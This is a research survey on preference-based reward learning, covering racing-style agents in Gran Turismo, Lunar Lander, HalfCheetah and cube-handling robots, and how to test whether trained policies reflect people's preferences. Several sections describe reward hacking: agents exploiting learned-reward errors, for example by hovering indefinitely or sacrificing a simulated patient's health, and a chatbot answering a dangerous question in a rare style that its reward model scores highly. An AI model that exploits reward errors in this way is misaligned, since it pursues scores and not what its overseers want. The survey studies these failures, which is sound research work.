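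This procedure can produce two styles from one reward. Suppose an agent's checkpoints average 7 collisions per race, with a standard deviation of 1. If the collision rates of 100 checkpoints are independent and normally distributed, the most aggressive checkpoint will have about 9.5 collisions per race and the most timid about 4.5.

The default reward had the same weights in both conditions, so it shows how large the effect might have been in the actual study. Agents trained on it averaged 9.3 collisions (standard error 1.5) under the aggressive criterion and 4.4 (standard error 1.1) under the timid one. For Soft-TAC, the averages were 24.1 (standard error 3.1) and 1.0 (standard error 0.2).

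The next table shows the gap between the aggressive and timid results for each reward, with its standard error. The researchers compare the two styles directly only for Soft-TAC. Each gap here is the difference between their reported averages, and its standard error assumes that the two results are independent.

| Gap between aggressive and timid | Default reward | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
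| Collisions | 4.9 ± 1.8 | 16.5 ± 4.4 | 23.1 ± 3.1 |
| Off-track instances | 1.2 ± 1.1 | 1.2 ± 1.4 | 7.3 ± 0.5 |
| Overtaking attempts | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 0.6 |
| Final place | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.8 | 1.6 ± 0.4 |

Selection could explain about a fifth of Soft-TAC's gap in collisions and a sixth of its gap in off-track instances. Both gaps are larger than the default reward's by about five standard errors. Selection could explain about half of Soft-TAC's gap in overtaking attempts and more than half of its gap in final place, and chance could explain why these two gaps are larger than the default reward's. For cross-entropy, only the gap in collisions is clearly larger than the default reward's.

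These shares are rough because selection may not affect all rewards equally. For example, if an agent almost never hits another car, choosing its most timid checkpoint cannot change its average much.

The selected checkpoints probably did drive differently from the others. Earlier work on GT Sophy found real differences in driving between checkpoints even after training had converged, and averaging over 552 cars removes much of the luck in a single race. But to the extent that the gap comes from the researchers choosing among checkpoints, the preference labels did not cause it.

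Luck matters more in the first round of testing, on the small subset of cars. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a checkpoint that correctly answered 66.7% of about 36 trivia questions but only 55.6% of 500. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

The racing results show similar drops. To pass the first round for fast driving, a checkpoint had to beat the built-in driver's lap time by more than 2.1%. Over all 552 cars, the default agents beat it by only 0.9% and the cross-entropy agents by 0.4%. The aggressive checkpoints needed at least seven overtaking attempts to pass the first round but averaged about four in the full test. Some checkpoints may have passed by luck, or the subset of cars used in the first round may have suited the agents.

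*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied how reliable such selection rules are. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures the effect of checkpoint selection across 24 ways of training language models. Reporting each model's best checkpoint instead of one from a fixed point in training raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. The main leads remained under either rule, but several methods separated by less than a point changed order. Similarly, in the racing results, the large gap in collisions holds up against the default reward, but the small gap in final place does not.

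### Similar rankings but different weights

The two rewards for fast driving ordered the labelled pairs almost equally well, with a TAC of 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy. If there were no ties, they misordered about 21 and 25 of the 1,429 pairs respectively. Despite this difference of roughly four pairs, their agents' lap times differed by seven seconds.

The progress weights, however, averaged 7.2 for Soft-TAC and 0.48 for cross-entropy. Dividing each reward by its progress weight sets the weight on progress to 1, as in the default reward, and shows how the other terms changed relative to progress. The fixed terms shrink to 14% of their usual size for Soft-TAC and grow to 208% for cross-entropy. The bonus for varied actions, which had a weight of 0.01, changes by the same factors.

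Comparing two recordings may reveal little about how to weigh progress against penalty. Suppose each unit of penalty subtracts 1 point, and the preferred recording has 10 more units of progress but 3 more units of penalty. Any progress weight above 0.3 ranks the pair correctly, so 0.48 and 7.2 both do. Now suppose that during training the agent can gain 1 unit of progress by accepting 3 units of penalty. This trade gains the agent 4.2 points if the weight is 7.2, but loses it 2.52 points if the weight is 0.48.

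Even among the Soft-TAC fits, TAC hardly depended on the weight. One fit ended with a weight of 3.9 and another with a weight of 8.2, and both had a TAC of 0.97.

The Soft-TAC agents drove faster, which is what the labels favoured. Their seven-second lead came mostly from how large the progress weight could grow under each loss, so it is not evidence that Soft-TAC learned the ordering much better. An engineer who set that weight to 7.2 by hand would have trained the same kind of agent without any labels.

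### The negative scores of the timid rewards

The timid rewards have negative TAC scores. Five of the six Soft-TAC fits scored −0.27 and the sixth −0.24. Five of the six cross-entropy fits scored −0.32 and the sixth −0.27. The negative sign is ambiguous, and the paper does not explain it.

The researchers may have scored the timid rewards against the timid labels. In that case, a TAC of −0.27 means that the reward ordered about 43 of the 118 pairs correctly, and −0.32 means about 40. Random ordering would get about 59 right. The agents would then have become timid even though their rewards usually gave the higher return to the more aggressive race.

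This can happen if the fixed terms dominate the returns of the recorded races. Suppose an aggressive race earns 100 points for progress and has 5 collisions, while a timid race earns 80 points and has 2. With a collision weight of 2.8, the returns are 86 and 74.4, so the aggressive race scores higher. But an agent trained on this reward still gains 2.8 points for every collision it avoids without losing progress, so it learns to avoid contact. It may end up more timid than any driver in the recordings.

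*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives an example of a wrong reward that trains good behaviour. In its grid world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward, and the network learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This rule matched the true reward because the agent hid the block when standing on it. When the researchers removed the block, the network still output a value close to 1.

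Michaud and colleagues then trained agents in a second world, with a goal in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Agents trained on it still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. They point out that the same reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

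The negative scores could also mean that the researchers scored the timid rewards against the aggressive labels. Reversing every label reverses the sign of TAC, so the scores against the timid labels would be 0.27 for most Soft-TAC fits and 0.32 for most cross-entropy fits. Both losses would then have produced rewards that agree weakly with the timid labels. The cross-entropy rewards would agree better, even though the cross-entropy agents were less timid on all four measures.

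The individual fits favour the first reading, that the scores use the timid labels. TAC was −0.32 at a collision weight of about 0.82, −0.27 at weights from 1.7 to 2.5, and −0.24 at a weight of 4.87. If the scores use the timid labels, agreement improved as the weight grew, as expected from training. If they use the aggressive labels, agreement with the timid labels fell as the weight grew, which would be odd because the stopping rule never replaced a model with one that had a lower TAC.

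The January version of the paper also had the two learned weights in each other's columns. The November version corrected the columns but kept the negative scores, which makes a simple sign error a little less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Under both readings, the agents whose rewards agreed better with the labels did not drive more distinctly. The timid Soft-TAC agents differed significantly from the default agents on all four measures, although their rewards had a TAC of about −0.27 or 0.27, depending on the reading. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents, whose rewards had a TAC of 0.77, clearly differed from the default agents only in collisions and off-track instances. The difference between −0.27 and −0.32 is only about three pairs, so it is weak evidence of which loss fitted the timid labels better.

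The fixed parts of the reward probably explain why the timid fits agreed much less with their labels. The timid labels are the reverse of the aggressive labels, so if every weight could have taken either sign, multiplying the aggressive reward by −1 would have given the timid fit the same TAC of 0.77. But the reward for progress was fixed, and no learned weight could be negative.

### How much the design decided

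No learned weight exceeded 8.2, so the upper limit of 15 had no direct effect. The lower limit of zero mattered much more. In 19 of the 24 aggressive and timid fits, one of the two weights is listed as zero, and in the other five the smaller weight was at most 0.10.

Nearly every fit thus either rewarded overtaking and ignored collisions, or penalised collisions and ignored overtaking. An engineer who had heard only the words "aggressive" and "timid" might well have done the same. The labels still had to determine which weight went to zero and how large the other became. But they could not have produced, for example, a driver who dislikes overtaking even when there is no risk of contact, because no available reward penalises overtaking.

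The outcome measures were also close to both the labels and the learned features. The experts judged races partly by overtaking and collisions, the learned weights applied to both, and the researchers then counted overtaking attempts and collisions. The definitions differ slightly. For example, the collision penalty depends on the squared difference in speed between the two cars, while the measure counts contacts above a set speed. But a large collision penalty should still reduce collisions whether or not it reflects what the experts wanted.

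These counts therefore mainly show that the agents responded to their rewards. They cannot show whether an expert would call the new drivers aggressive or timid, because driving style may include things nobody counted, such as how late a driver brakes behind another car.

An agent can also do well on a measure in a way its designers find crude. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco and colleagues trained an agent to fight machines in the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. Three of the agent's styles rewarded it for removing machine parts, with each style targeting different kinds of parts. In these styles, the agent removed about twice as many parts as in its others. But the reward did not distinguish detaching a part from destroying it, so the agent learned to use explosive ammunition that often removed several parts at once, and the three styles looked much alike.

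Off-track instances are a more independent measure in the racing study, because no learned weight applied to them. The experts associated leaving the track with aggressive driving, and the aggressive Soft-TAC agents left it much more often than the timid ones. This could mean that the learned reward extended to a part of the style it did not directly describe. It could also be another effect of scale, since a large reward for overtaking makes the fixed penalties less important.

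### Distinct styles without preference labels

Capobianco and colleagues also trained a Gran Turismo agent to drive more or less aggressively without fitting anything to preferences. They gave it two distances to keep from other cars, up to 2 metres lengthways and up to 1 metre sideways, and penalised it for coming closer. With d for the actual distance to an opponent and m for the requested margin, the style reward is

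style reward = min(0, d₁ − m₁) + min(0, d₂ − m₂)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the lengthways and sideways directions. The reward is summed over nearby opponents. If the requested margins are 1 metre and 0.5 metres and the actual distances are 0.4 metres and 0.7 metres, the penalty is 0.6. As with the fuel and tyre penalties, the agent received the current margins as an input, so a single policy learned a range of styles.

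The researchers tested the agent in four-lap races between five cars of the same model and averaged the results over 50 models. When the agent started at the back, it gained more places and won more often with smaller sideways margins, but it also collided more. When it started at the front, smaller margins helped it keep its lead by blocking opponents, again with more collisions.

The agent trained on the Le Mans circuit with more than 500 cars, a setting similar to the preference study's. The two sets of collision counts are not comparable, because the races had different lengths and numbers of opponents. But the experiment shows that a hand-written reward can produce a recognisable range from timid to aggressive driving, so such a range cannot by itself show that an agent learned from human judgements.

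The margins also made aggression more successful. Capobianco's agent won more races as it became more aggressive, whereas the aggressive Soft-TAC agents finished slightly behind the default agents on average.

### What the aggressive labels contributed

Even if these explanations are correct, the learned reward weights clearly changed how the agents drove. Selection cannot easily explain differences between agents that the researchers selected by the same rule. Under the aggressive criterion, Soft-TAC agents had 14.8 more collisions per race (standard error 3.4) and 4.3 more off-track instances (standard error 1.1) than default agents. Under the timid criterion, they had 3.4 fewer collisions (standard error 1.1).

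The aggressive labels also contributed to those weights. The six Soft-TAC fits started from random weights, and all ended with an overtaking weight between 2.73 and 2.82 and a collision weight of at most 0.10. Their TAC of 0.77 means they ordered about 104 of the 118 pairs as the experts did. The same labels clearly separate these rewards from the timid ones, which would score no higher than 0.32 under either reading of the negative signs.

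The researchers appear to have calculated this TAC on the same pairs they used for fitting, which usually inflates a score. But the reward had only two adjustable weights, so it had little capacity to overfit 118 pairs. The result is reasonable evidence that the aggressive reward captured much of how the experts ranked these races. It is weaker evidence about races unlike the recorded ones, including those later driven by agents trained on the reward.

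The aggressive rewards trained with cross-entropy had lower TAC scores than the Soft-TAC rewards, from 0.56 to 0.69, and agents trained on them left the track about half as often. In the aggressive condition, unlike the timid one, the rewards that agreed better with the labels also produced more extreme driving. But with only two losses, the difference in driving could also be due to reward scale, because the Soft-TAC rewards had about twice the overtaking weight.

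The aggressive agents also lacked part of the style the experts had described, since they attempted no more overtakes than the default agents.

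## Can a reward model rank well and still train the wrong behaviour?

In Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues got the best agents from the environment's default reward, even though it agreed with the annotator less than the learned rewards did. The default reward had a TAC of 0.62, so if there were no ties, it ordered about 120 of the 148 labelled pairs as the annotator did. The 20 learned rewards had TAC scores from 0.80 to 0.88, or about 133 to 139 pairs. Agents trained on the default reward always landed on the pad, while those trained on the learned rewards did so only 50–70% of the time.

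These scores favour the learned rewards, because the researchers appear to have calculated them on the same pairs used for fitting. But the rewards practitioners tuned by hand show a similar mismatch. Agents trained on one with a TAC of 0.68 never landed on the pad, while agents trained on another with a TAC of 0.62 always did.

These two hand-tuned rewards were almost the same. Both gave 10 points for a safe landing, took away 10 for a crash, and gave equal weight to approaching the pad and to touching the ground with a leg. The unsuccessful reward also subtracted 0.1 points per engine for every step in which that engine fired, and penalised tilting more heavily.

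The fuel penalty could explain the failure, although the researchers did not test this. Suppose a careful landing takes 200 steps and fires both engines in half of them. With the training discount of 0.99, the fuel penalty subtracts 8.7 points and the landing bonus adds only 1.3, for a total of −7.4. The penalty for crashing after 70 steps is 4.9 points, so a quick crash that uses little fuel would score higher. The fuel penalty may also have raised the reward's TAC, because the annotator preferred a quick crash to one that followed a long, wasteful hover.

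TAC was still informative. Agents trained on the four hand-tuned rewards with scores of 0.61 or less never landed on the pad, while five of the seven rewards with higher scores produced agents that landed there in most attempts. Across all 11 rewards, the rank correlation between TAC and landing rate is about 0.65.

### Behaviour the labels never covered

A reward model learns from recorded behaviour, but training moves the agent towards whatever the model scores highest. The agent may end up in states that are rare in the recordings, where the model's scores can be very inaccurate. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term **error–regret mismatch** for cases where a reward model has a low average error on the data distribution, but the policy that maximises its scores performs poorly.

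Error here is the average gap between the learned and true rewards, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret here describes a whole policy rather than a clip, and runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

Their theorem has a reassuring half. If the data include every combination of state and action, a low enough error guarantees that regret stays below any chosen limit L. It is enough that

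error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of policies' average returns / range of rewards) × p × L

where p is the share of the data that shows the rarest combination. The factors before p never multiply to more than 0.71. In a task with a million combinations, p is at most one in a million. To keep regret below 0.1, the average error would then have to be less than about 0.00000007 of the reward range. The researchers prove that this requirement is at most √2 times stricter than necessary.

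In practice, engineers stop training at some larger error. The guarantee then fails if a bad policy's states and actions make up a smaller share of the data than that error. One can prove this by constructing a reward model that is wrong only about the bad policy.

Suppose a landing craft starts each episode high above the pad, and only 1 in 1,000 training steps shows it hovering there. A reward model could match the true reward on every other step but give hovering there the highest possible reward. Its average error would be at most 0.1% of the reward range. If the hovering steps came from a few clips, the model would also rank nearly all the labelled pairs correctly. But an agent could maximise this reward by hovering there forever.

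The same problem affects reward models trained on comparisons, because a low average error also keeps several common training losses low. Fluri and colleagues prove that penalising the agent for moving away from a trusted policy doesn't remove the problem, although it then requires the bad behaviour to be even rarer in the data.

Collecting different data may not help if there are many ways to behave badly. Suppose engineers accept an error of 1%, and there are 100 bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair. At least one of them must make up 1% or less of any dataset, so a reward model could score that policy wrongly and stay within the accepted error. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that can answer a dangerous question in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some harmful style will be rare in the training data,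 and the reward model could wrongly score it highly.

These worst-case results show that a misleading reward model exists, but not that training is likely to find it, and neural networks often do better than the worst case. The construction also requires a reward model flexible enough to be wrong about only one rare behaviour. The linear reward in Lunar Lander is less flexible because each of its eight weights affects many clips. It can still fail when an agent finds a combination of features that the clips did not show, such as a crash with a very small penalty.

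### Rewards that fail with a new agent

A reward model can work well for the agent it was learned with but train a new agent badly, which McKinney and colleagues (2023) call a relearning failure. In their HalfCheetah experiment, described earlier, more practice by the original agent made these failures worse. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so the extra practice changed only what the clips showed. The clips ranged from poor to good running when the agent practised for 1 million steps in total, but nearly all of them showed good running when it practised for 8 million.

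In the two-room world, averaging five networks fixed the fresh agents' failures but made almost no difference to the original agents, so testing only the original agents would not have revealed the problem.

A newer test appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Its method starts with a flawed reward that a person has written and learns a correction, g, from preferences:

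repaired reward = written reward + g

In one task, a program gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The written reward puts the cost of treatment first, so an agent trained on it sacrifices the patient's health. The method compares this agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, refits g to the preferences, retrains the agent and repeats.

When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction g can fit the label by either raising the return of the preferred trajectory or lowering the return of the rejected one. The method's loss favours lowering the rejected one, and it discourages corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Agents trained with the standard cross-entropy loss earned less reward and had less stable results in all four test tasks. The labels alone were therefore not enough to determine which correction would train a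 good agent.

The researchers then trained new agents on the repaired rewards in three tasks: insulin dosing, traffic control and pandemic policy. With about as much training as the method had used, the agents were near-optimal in all three. With much longer training, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but deteriorated in insulin dosing. This shows that a learned reward can work for a new agent and still fail when an agent optimises it for longer. The experiment used simulated labels and three random seeds per task.

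*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern in a wide range of environments. Training on a reward that only approximates the true goal often improves true performance up to a point and then reduces it. The paper proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline.

### Correct rankings with too weak a slope

A reward may also rank everything correctly but give the agent too little guidance. Training usually improves a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average reward. If that average hardly changes between nearby policies, learning is very slow.

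Suppose a robot currently runs at either 0 or 1 metre per second, and chooses the faster speed with probability p. Its policy has one parameter, and p is the logistic function of that parameter. The slope that training follows is

slope = p(1 − p) × (reward at 1 − reward at 0)

**Reward variance** measures how much the reward varies across the behaviour that the current policy produces. Here it equals p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two rewards, so

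slope = √(p(1 − p)) × √(reward variance)

The first factor is never more than one half. If the reward variance is close to zero, the slope must be too.

Now suppose the user wants a speed of 5. One reward is minus the distance from the target speed divided by 5, which gives −1 at speed 0 and −0.8 at speed 1. Another is e^(−(speed − 5)²), which is almost zero at both speeds and differs between them by only 0.0000001. Both rewards rank every pair of speeds correctly, but with p = 0.5 the slope is 0.05 for the first and 0.00000003 for the second. The second reward therefore gives a slow robot almost no signal to speed up.

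Razin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Training is slow when a reward model's scores hardly vary across the current policy's answers, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can train a better policy in the same time. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may score another's answers too similarly to train it quickly.

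A similar effect may have helped the default reward in Lunar Lander. It gives progress towards the pad the same weight as a safe landing, so the policy gets feedback on whether it is moving the right way even early in training. The learned rewards, on average, weighted landing about five times as heavily as progress. Muslimani and colleagues did not test whether this made learning harder.

### Using other users' agents as stepping stones

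Kim and Choi's reward models ranked at least 90% of held-out pairs correctly, but the agents trained separately on each model mainly satisfied the users who wanted slow movement. A user's satisfaction was 1 when the robot's behaviour matched their target and fell quickly towards 0 as the behaviour moved away from it.

Longer training barely helped the HalfCheetah users who wanted high speeds. For a target speed of 5, satisfaction was 0.001 after both 0.4 million and 3.2 million training steps. For a target of 3.75, more training sometimes made the result worse. A bonus for exploring new states helped, but a large gap remained.

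Their new method, CurriPO, trains agents for easier users first and uses them as starting points for harder ones. It keeps a collection of saved policies, which at first contains only the untrained one, and repeats these steps:

1. Run every saved policy briefly and score its behaviour with every user's reward model. The score is a percentile, so 0.6 means that the behaviour matches or beats 60% of the stored clips in that user's eyes.
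2. Consider only the users for whom some saved policy reaches at least 0.6. Among them, choose the user whose best score is lowest.
3. Start from that user's best saved policy and train it on their reward for 400,000 steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.
4. Save the result.

The process stops when every user has a policy that scores at least 0.9, or when it reaches a limit on training steps. Each user then gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest. The method can return to a user later if a new policy is a better starting point. Training on a user's reward sometimes lowered their satisfaction when it started from one policy but raised it substantially when it started from another.

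Across the test settings, average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the strongest competing method. With 100 users and error-free labels, it rose from 0.35 with separate training to 0.51 for HalfCheetah users who cared only about speed, and from 0.14 to 0.28 for Hopper users who cared about speed and height. Training took 1.6 hours instead of 22. The lowest satisfaction among 12 HalfCheetah users who cared only about speed also rose, from 0.018 to 0.348.

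Having more policies to choose from explains little of this gain. When Kim and Choi let each user pick from all the separately trained agents, average satisfaction rose by less than 0.03 in almost every setting. The order of training mattered much more. The table shows satisfaction for five HalfCheetah users when the researchers shuffled the order of the same intermediate rewards.

| Target speed | 2 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
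|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | 0.428 | 0.212 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 0.128 |
| CurriPO's order | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.433 | 0.441 | 0.445 |

Separate training and CurriPO used identical reward models. Training on the reward for the user with a target of 5 could therefore raise satisfaction from 0.001 to 0.445, but only from a suitable starting point. This is strong evidence that most of the original failure came from policy training, not from how the reward model ranked behaviour.

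Kim and Choi did not measure reward variance, so the study does not establish that low variance was the cause. The robot may also have settled into a slow gait that it could not turn into a fast one without first getting worse. Each result averages only three runs, and all the users were scripted. People may be more forgiving of near misses than these users, who gave almost no credit for running at the wrong speed.

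### Right choices for the wrong reason

A reward model can rank familiar clips correctly by relying on a feature that the annotator does not care about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm and two cubes. The preferred clip always showed the arm handling the larger cube. In the training clips for the picking task, the larger cube was also always red, so size and colour explained the labels equally well.

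An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, little better than guessing. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model usually preferred the wrong cube. The effect varied between tasks, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 99% for pushing a cube with the robot's state as input instead of images.

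The researchers then added a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. The method splits each trajectory's representation into a part along this direction and a remainder, both of which contribute to the reward. One loss term trains the first part to explain the preference. The stricter version adds a term that pushes the two trajectories' remainders to contribute equally, to keep colour from deciding the comparison.

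They trained this version on picking and placing together. The larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, which already gave the model some evidence against relying on colour. With the colours swapped, accuracy on picking was 60% without reasons and 82% with them. Training the model to also predict the reason gave only 62%, so most of the gain came from separating the two parts. In another test, accuracy on picking was still 78% when only a quarter of the labels had reasons.

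Reasons did not always improve ranking accuracy. With four training tasks, accuracy on pulling a cube was 91% without reasons and 86% with the stricter version of the reason-based method. But policies trained on the reason-based rewards generally succeeded more often in the colour-swapped scenes, so the benefit extended beyond ranking.

A program produced all the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason always named exactly the right feature. Real annotators may give vague reasons or overlook what influenced them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reliable reasons may be hard to obtain.

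### Different preferences behind similar behaviour

Suppose one annotator wants the large cube and another wants the red one. In the original training scenes the large cube is also the red one, so both annotators would choose the same clips and their agents would pick up the same cube. Neither the labels nor the agents' behaviour would show that the annotators wanted different things until a scene had a small red cube and a large blue one. Changes to the reward that leave every label unchanged can likewise have no visible effect in the training scenes but alter behaviour in new ones.

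Agents can also behave alike when their reward models do reflect different preferences. If one user wants HalfCheetah to run at a speed of 4.5 and another wants 5, their rewards differ, but both agents may get stuck at a much lower speed. Their similar behaviour would then be due to a shared difficulty in training. Giving both agents a better starting point could allow the difference in rewards to show in their behaviour.

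In the Hopper results of Muslimani and colleagues, the Soft-TAC agents' average returns fell in a fairly narrow range across the six annotators. The annotators may have wanted similar things. But all their agents earned less than half as much as agents trained on the task's own reward, so the agents could also have got stuck in similar ways.

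## How can one test whether a policy reflects a person's preferences?

To check whether training captured a preference, researchers can test the learned reward on behaviour it was not fitted to and ask people to judge the finished agents. These tests are more informative than checking whether policies behave differently or similarly, which does not settle the question.

### Testing the reward on new pairs

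The simplest check is to set some labelled pairs aside before fitting and measure the reward's accuracy or TAC on them. The result depends on how engineers pick those pairs. In the fast-driving data, 56 recordings produced 1,429 pairs, so each recording appears in about 51 pairs. If engineers set aside a random fifth of the pairs, each recording would still appear in about 40 training pairs. Most of the held-out labels could then be inferred from the training pairs, because if recording A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. A stricter test sets aside whole recordings. Holding out 11 of the 56 leaves up to 55 test pairs in which both recordings are new to the model. For the aggressive and timid data, engineers could hold out some of the 21 groups of races.

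Small test sets give imprecise scores. A reward that orders 88% of pairs correctly has a TAC of 0.76, with a standard error of about 0.13 on 25 independent pairs and 0.065 on 100. The uncertainty is larger when pairs share recordings.

Two studies seem to differ on how many labels TAC needs. In their 2025 grid-game test, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 10 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with scores from 1,200 (standard deviation 0.13 across samples). With 100 trajectories, the correlation was 0.98. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that TAC predicted success clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences. The method in that study had collected at most 40, so its TAC-based filter probably helped little.

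Part of the gap comes from the units, since a full ranking of 10 trajectories contains 45 pairs and a ranking of 25 contains 300. The racing study also measured something harder, whether the score predicts success. The grid-game test measured whether a small sample gives the same score as a large one, using error-free labels from the task's own metric.

The 2026 study's own check, with samples of 25 to 100 pairs, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average score over many random samples would stay about the same even if each sample were unreliable. The shrinking standard error is more informative. The study also found that a reward can be scored about as well from 50-second excerpts as from whole races, which is useful but comes from only one game.

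Held-out recordings come from the old drivers, but the new agent may behave in ways none of them did. Engineers can therefore record the trained agent, ask the same person to compare its runs, and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. If accuracy is high on the old recordings and low on the new ones, training has probably led the agent to behaviour that the reward scores wrongly. The new pairs need some variety, for example from several checkpoints, because if all the runs look alike, the person will be guessing and accuracy will be close to 50% even for a good reward. This test also doesn't cover better behaviour that the agent never found. Training another agent from scratch can reveal further errors.

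### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers can also compare reward functions directly, without training an agent. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, first rewrites both rewards in a standard form that removes potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between their values over a chosen set of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. STARC, which Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024, also starts by putting each reward in a standard form. It then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the remaining difference. A small STARC distance guarantees that a policy optimised for one reward cannot do very badly under the other.

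These distances can detect errors that TAC misses. In the earlier delivery example, clear video gave parcels a weight of 1.39 and blurred video gave them 0.41, while the weight on damage stayed at 1. Both rewards rank the training clips identically, so TAC can't distinguish them. If parcels and damage vary independently and equally from step to step, and there is no shaping to remove, ρ is 0.85 and the EPIC distance is 0.28.

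However, one needs the true reward to check whether a learned reward is right. Muslimani and colleagues give this as a reason for using TAC. Researchers who simulate their users have the true reward, but nobody has it for a real person. Without it, the distances can still show whether the rewards learned from two people differ, or whether repeated fits to one person's labels agree. The distances also depend on which steps are included, so a reward may look accurate only because the comparison left out the states where it fails.

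### Separating the labels' effect from chance

A fair test of the policies starts with a rule for choosing checkpoints that is set before anyone sees the results and is the same for every condition. In Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues always tested the agents saved at epochs 8,000, 8,500, 9,000, 9,500 and 10,000. Doing the same in Gran Turismo 7, instead of choosing checkpoints by style, would have avoided the selection effect described earlier.

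The next step is to train several agents per condition from different random starts and compare the gap between conditions with the spread within them. In the racing results, aggressive agents trained with cross-entropy attempted more overtakes on average than timid ones, but the reported standard errors imply a large spread between agents. If the results are roughly normal, comparing one agent of each type would show the aggressive agent attempting fewer overtakes about a quarter of the time. For collisions under Soft-TAC, the chance of such a reversal is below 1%.

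The number of agents also limits how strong the evidence can be. With three agents per condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if every agent in one condition beats every agent in the other, a one-sided rank test gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. With six agents per condition, there are 924 ways, and the smallest possible p is about 0.001. Running more races with the same agents does not change this, because it only measures the same few training runs more precisely.

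Muslimani and colleagues (2025) trained agents on each reward with three learning algorithms, 18 settings per algorithm and 10 random seeds, because a single algorithm may happen to suit one reward.

Engineers could add a control by shuffling the preference labels at random and repeating the whole process, including the choice of checkpoints. Any differences between agents trained on different shuffles would come from the process itself. If agents trained on the real labels differ much more, the labels caused most of that difference, but this doesn't establish that anyone wanted the resulting behaviour.

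### The crossed blind test

To find out whether people want the resulting behaviour, one has to ask them. Suppose two people, A and B, label clips separately, and engineers train several agents on each person's labels. They record all the agents in the same cars, on the same track and against the same opponents. They then hide which agent is which and show the clips in random order. Both people rate every clip from 1 to 10 for how much they would like a car to drive that way. The averages might be:

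| | Policy trained for A | Policy trained for B |
|---|---|---|
| A's rating | 8 | 5 |
| B's rating | 4 | 7 |

Each person prefers their own policy by 3 points, which is the pattern that capture requires.

Suppose instead that B had rated the policies 7 and 6. The policies are as distinct as before, but both people prefer the one trained for A, perhaps because it drives more competently. On average, people still rate their own policy (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point higher than the other, so reporting only the average would hide that B prefers A's policy. One should also compare ratings within each row, because some people rate everything more strictly than others.

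Asking people to choose between clips avoids the problem of rating scales. If A picks the clip from A's own policy in 15 of 20 pairs, someone guessing would do at least as well only 2% of the time, compared with 6% for 14 of 20. The clips should come from several agents trained for each person, or the result may reflect one lucky training run.

Including a policy trained on the default reward also helps, because A may prefer A's policy to B's and still like the default best. In that case, learning from A's labels did not produce the policy A would choose. If neither person has a favourite, they may want the same thing. Engineers can check this by having both people label some of the same clips at the start.

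The racing study would need a different version of the test, because its aggressive and timid labels are the same rankings in opposite order. The experts could rank races by the new agents without knowing which reward had trained each agent. This would show whether the agents look aggressive or timid to an expert. Testing preference would also require people who want each style.

### When people judged the driving

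*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) came close to a crossed test, although its cars replayed recorded driving and were not trained on preferences. Fifteen students drove in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers in four cars: one replayed their own driving, one replayed another participant's, one was aggressive and one was defensive. Nobody told them that one of the cars replayed their own driving.

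In a pilot, people recognised their own driving from quirks caused by the simulator, such as braking too early because the pedal was stiff. To keep the test blind, the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the recorded paths.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four driving tasks. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own (p = 0.012), though the difference varied between tasks. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of participants failed to identify their own style, yet 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. One participant complained that a car replaying their own driving left more room than they would have.

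A test should ask people which car they would rather ride in, because asking which car drives like them may give a different answer. Matching a person's recorded driving is also poor evidence that a policy has captured their preference. But this evidence comes from a small sample of young people in a simulator that did not move, which may have affected how they perceived speed.

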